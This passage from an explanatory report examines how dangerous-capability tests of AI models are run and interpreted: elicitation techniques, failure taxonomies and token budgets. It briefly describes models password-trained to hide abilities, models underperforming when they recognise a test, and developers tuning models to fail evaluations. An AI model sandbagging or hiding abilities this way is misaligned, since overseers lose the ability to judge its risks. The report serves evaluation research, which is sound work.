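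A limit of 3% may not be reassuring, because if the rate really were 3%, another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). This matters most for tasks where one success is enough and failures do little harm to the person trying, such as breaking into a computer that doesn't lock people out after failed attempts.

The limit also applies only to the prompt and set-up that the tester used. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives the example of a bug that cuts off part of the task instructions. A hundred failures with that bug would show that the model rarely succeeds with incomplete instructions, but not how it would do with complete ones. Similarly, a limit based on 100 attempts at one problem does not apply to other problems of the same kind.

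### When a developer relies on a failure

Companies and governments base decisions about releasing models partly on tests for dangerous abilities, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy listing the abilities that would require stronger safeguards. They report test results in a system card, a document released with a new model.

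In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model does not cross the threshold for automated AI research in the company's framework, and that it is "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". By saying "not close", Anthropic claims a margin. This matters because a better prompt might be enough to take a model across a threshold it narrowly misses, whereas testers would have to have missed a much larger improvement if the model falls far short.

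METR asks evaluators to state that any safety margin they have calculated is large enough to cover later improvements in elicitation, and that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR suggests checking these statements afterwards by having another team try to get better performance from the model. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions outside testing of this general kind, and Anthropic reports that METR's findings were consistent with its own assessment. Such agreement is stronger evidence if the two teams used different methods.

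Safeguards make it harder to tell what a model can do from how it behaves in public. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and is available only to a few trusted partners. If Fable 5 fails a biology task because of a safeguard, the underlying model may still have the ability, and someone who stole the model or got round the safeguard could use that ability.

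Developers use red teams, groups of people who look for ways to make a model behave dangerously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low, especially if the team had little time or limited access to the model.

### Bringing out a model's best performance

Elicitation reduces the chance that a failure comes from the way the tester set up the test. The main techniques help with different problems.

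| Technique | Example | Problem it may solve |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Tell the model to divide the task into parts | The model answers before working through the problem |
| Examples | Show it a few solved problems | It misunderstands what kind of answer the tester wants |
| Tools | Let it run code or search the internet | It makes slips in calculation or can't check its work |
| Further training | Train it to follow instructions and use its tools | It refuses, or uses the tools badly |

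The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses several other techniques, described in its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Testers can generate several answers and choose the best, or have copies of a model criticise each other's work. They can also put the model inside a scaffold, software that guides it through repeated steps of planning, acting and revising. Under the protocol, researchers should start with a baseline and a pilot study, and report techniques that didn't help as well as those that did.

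A model will still fail some tasks after this work, and testers have to decide which failures are evidence that it lacks an ability. METR divides the failures into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Example | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses, or submits an answer without checking it despite having time | Fixes the problem and runs the task again, or counts the run as a success |
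| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Treats it as spurious, or tries to fix it on practice tasks and counts any failures that remain |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Tries to fix it on practice tasks and counts any failures that remain |

METR counts a failure caused by the model's habits as spurious only if an attentive person without expert knowledge could notice and correct it. This condition limits how much help the model gets, because an expert's corrections to its reasoning might supply the ability being tested. METR also expects a spurious failure to recur in much the same form. For example, always assuming that a task is easier than it looks is a bad habit, but misjudging tasks in both directions may reflect poor judgment.

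When a run fails for a spurious reason, such as a refusal, fixing the problem and running the task again gives better evidence than counting the run as a success, because a model that stops refusing may still be unable to do the task. METR's *autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that testers will overestimate a model's ability if they wrongly treat failures as spurious, and underestimate it if they overlook a limitation that someone else could easily fix. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses and had not tested whether failures fall into these three kinds.

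Researchers can test whether elicitation works by trying it on a model that they know has a hidden ability. For *The Elicitation Game* (2025), researchers trained language models to reveal an ability only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. Further training worked best. When a technique failed, they knew the result was a false negative because they knew the model had the ability. Testers can't be sure of this with ordinary models. But an ability that researchers have hidden on purpose may be easier or harder to bring out than one hidden by an awkward test. *The Elicitation Game* also notes that people have sometimes discovered a model's abilities long after its release.

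A model may also underperform because it recognises a test or has some reason to do badly.

### Does further training reveal the ability or teach it?

If a model passes a test only after further training, the training may have taught it the ability or revealed one it already had, and it is often hard to tell which.

Testers can reduce the problem by training the model to handle the demands of the test without training the ability itself. For example, they could use harmless programming tasks to teach it to use the command line and write reports, then test whether it can find security holes. If it now finds them, the training is unlikely to have taught it how to find them.

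For safety, it often matters less whether training revealed or taught an ability than whether someone else could do the same training. METR therefore tries to measure what a model could do after a plausible amount of improvement. It gives three reasons:

- Someone may steal the model or download an openly available copy, then train it further.
- Even without access to the model's parameters, a large number of users will try many prompts and tools.
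- A developer may have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the evaluation while leaving most of the ability intact.

The amount of effort should therefore depend on whom the developer is worried about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's commitment to use further training, optimised prompts, tools and several cooperating copies of a model, and to consider the resources available to the relevant attackers. The reviewers scored this commitment 75% and wanted the company to state what resources it assumed attackers would have and how much computing power it would spend on further training.

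### How much difference does elicitation make?

Some of the largest measured gains come from letting a model work for longer. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete with an 80% chance of success, measured by the time a skilled person would need. For the most capable models, that length was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

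Suppose a safety framework required stronger safeguards for models that could reliably do ten-hour tasks. Tested with the smaller budget, these models would appear to fall short of that threshold by a factor of five, but the same models would exceed it with the larger budget.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the hardest tasks first. AISI tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours. None completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. Newer models also gained more from large budgets than older ones, so a budget big enough for last year's models may be too small for this year's.

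More tokens don't always help. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. They compared the token budgets that evaluators normally use with larger ones, and averaged the gains across the models.

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget in tokens | Gain in points |
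|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely, and the one for FrontierMath comes from only 12 problems. The small gains for TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are partly due to their large starting budgets. When AISI started from 1 million tokens and raised the budget to 10 million, performance on software engineering tasks rose by about 25%. A reported gain from elicitation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its baseline.

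HealthBench is different because its usual token budget was small, and making it hundreds of times larger made almost no difference. This is fairly good evidence that a lack of tokens was not limiting the models' performance. It does not rule out other obstacles, and McFadyen and colleagues point out that better tools or a different way of using the tokens might have helped.

The same reasoning can support a claim that a model lacks an ability. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving well before its budget of 100 million tokens ran out, and McFadyen and colleagues think it had reached the limit of its ability. The test was not impossible, because Mythos Preview got much further under the same procedure. That procedure may still have suited Mythos Preview better, but the claim that Sonnet 4.5 could not complete this attack with these tools is much stronger than it would have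 been after a run of 2 million tokens.

Other comparisons cover a wider range of techniques. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training the model with 5 to 20 times more computing power would. *Frontier Lag* cites experiments by METR in which changing the elicitation made a much larger difference than changing the version of the model. METR cautions that the tasks it chose may have exaggerated the effect, because their difficulty may have suited the best systems built on GPT-4 at the time.

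### Can testers try too hard?

A tester with unlimited time and money can get results that ordinary users will never see. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiment, a model could submit up to 999 answers to a question, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, their figures imply that about 24% of first answers were correct. With repeated attempts, the success rate rose to about 50% when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and to about 33% when they didn't.

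Even the 33% is generous, because a user who receives several different answers may not know which one to believe. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

Whether the generous score is misleading depends on the task. An attacker breaking into a computer finds out at once whether an attempt has worked, so repeated attempts with feedback are a realistic test. A patient asking for medical advice has no such feedback and can't safely try a dozen answers.

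Laboratory tests can also overstate how useful a model is in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which an AI system wrote working code, but people still had to do a lot of work on its documentation, formatting and quality before they could use it in a real project. To find out what a model helps ordinary users achieve, researchers have to give it to some users and compare them with similar people who don't have it.

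McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting how performance changes with the budget instead of giving a single score. Results at high budgets indicate what a well-funded group might achieve, and those at low budgets indicate what people with fewer resources might. AISI expects budgets that most users can't afford today to become affordable as token prices fall, which could narrow the gap between the two groups.
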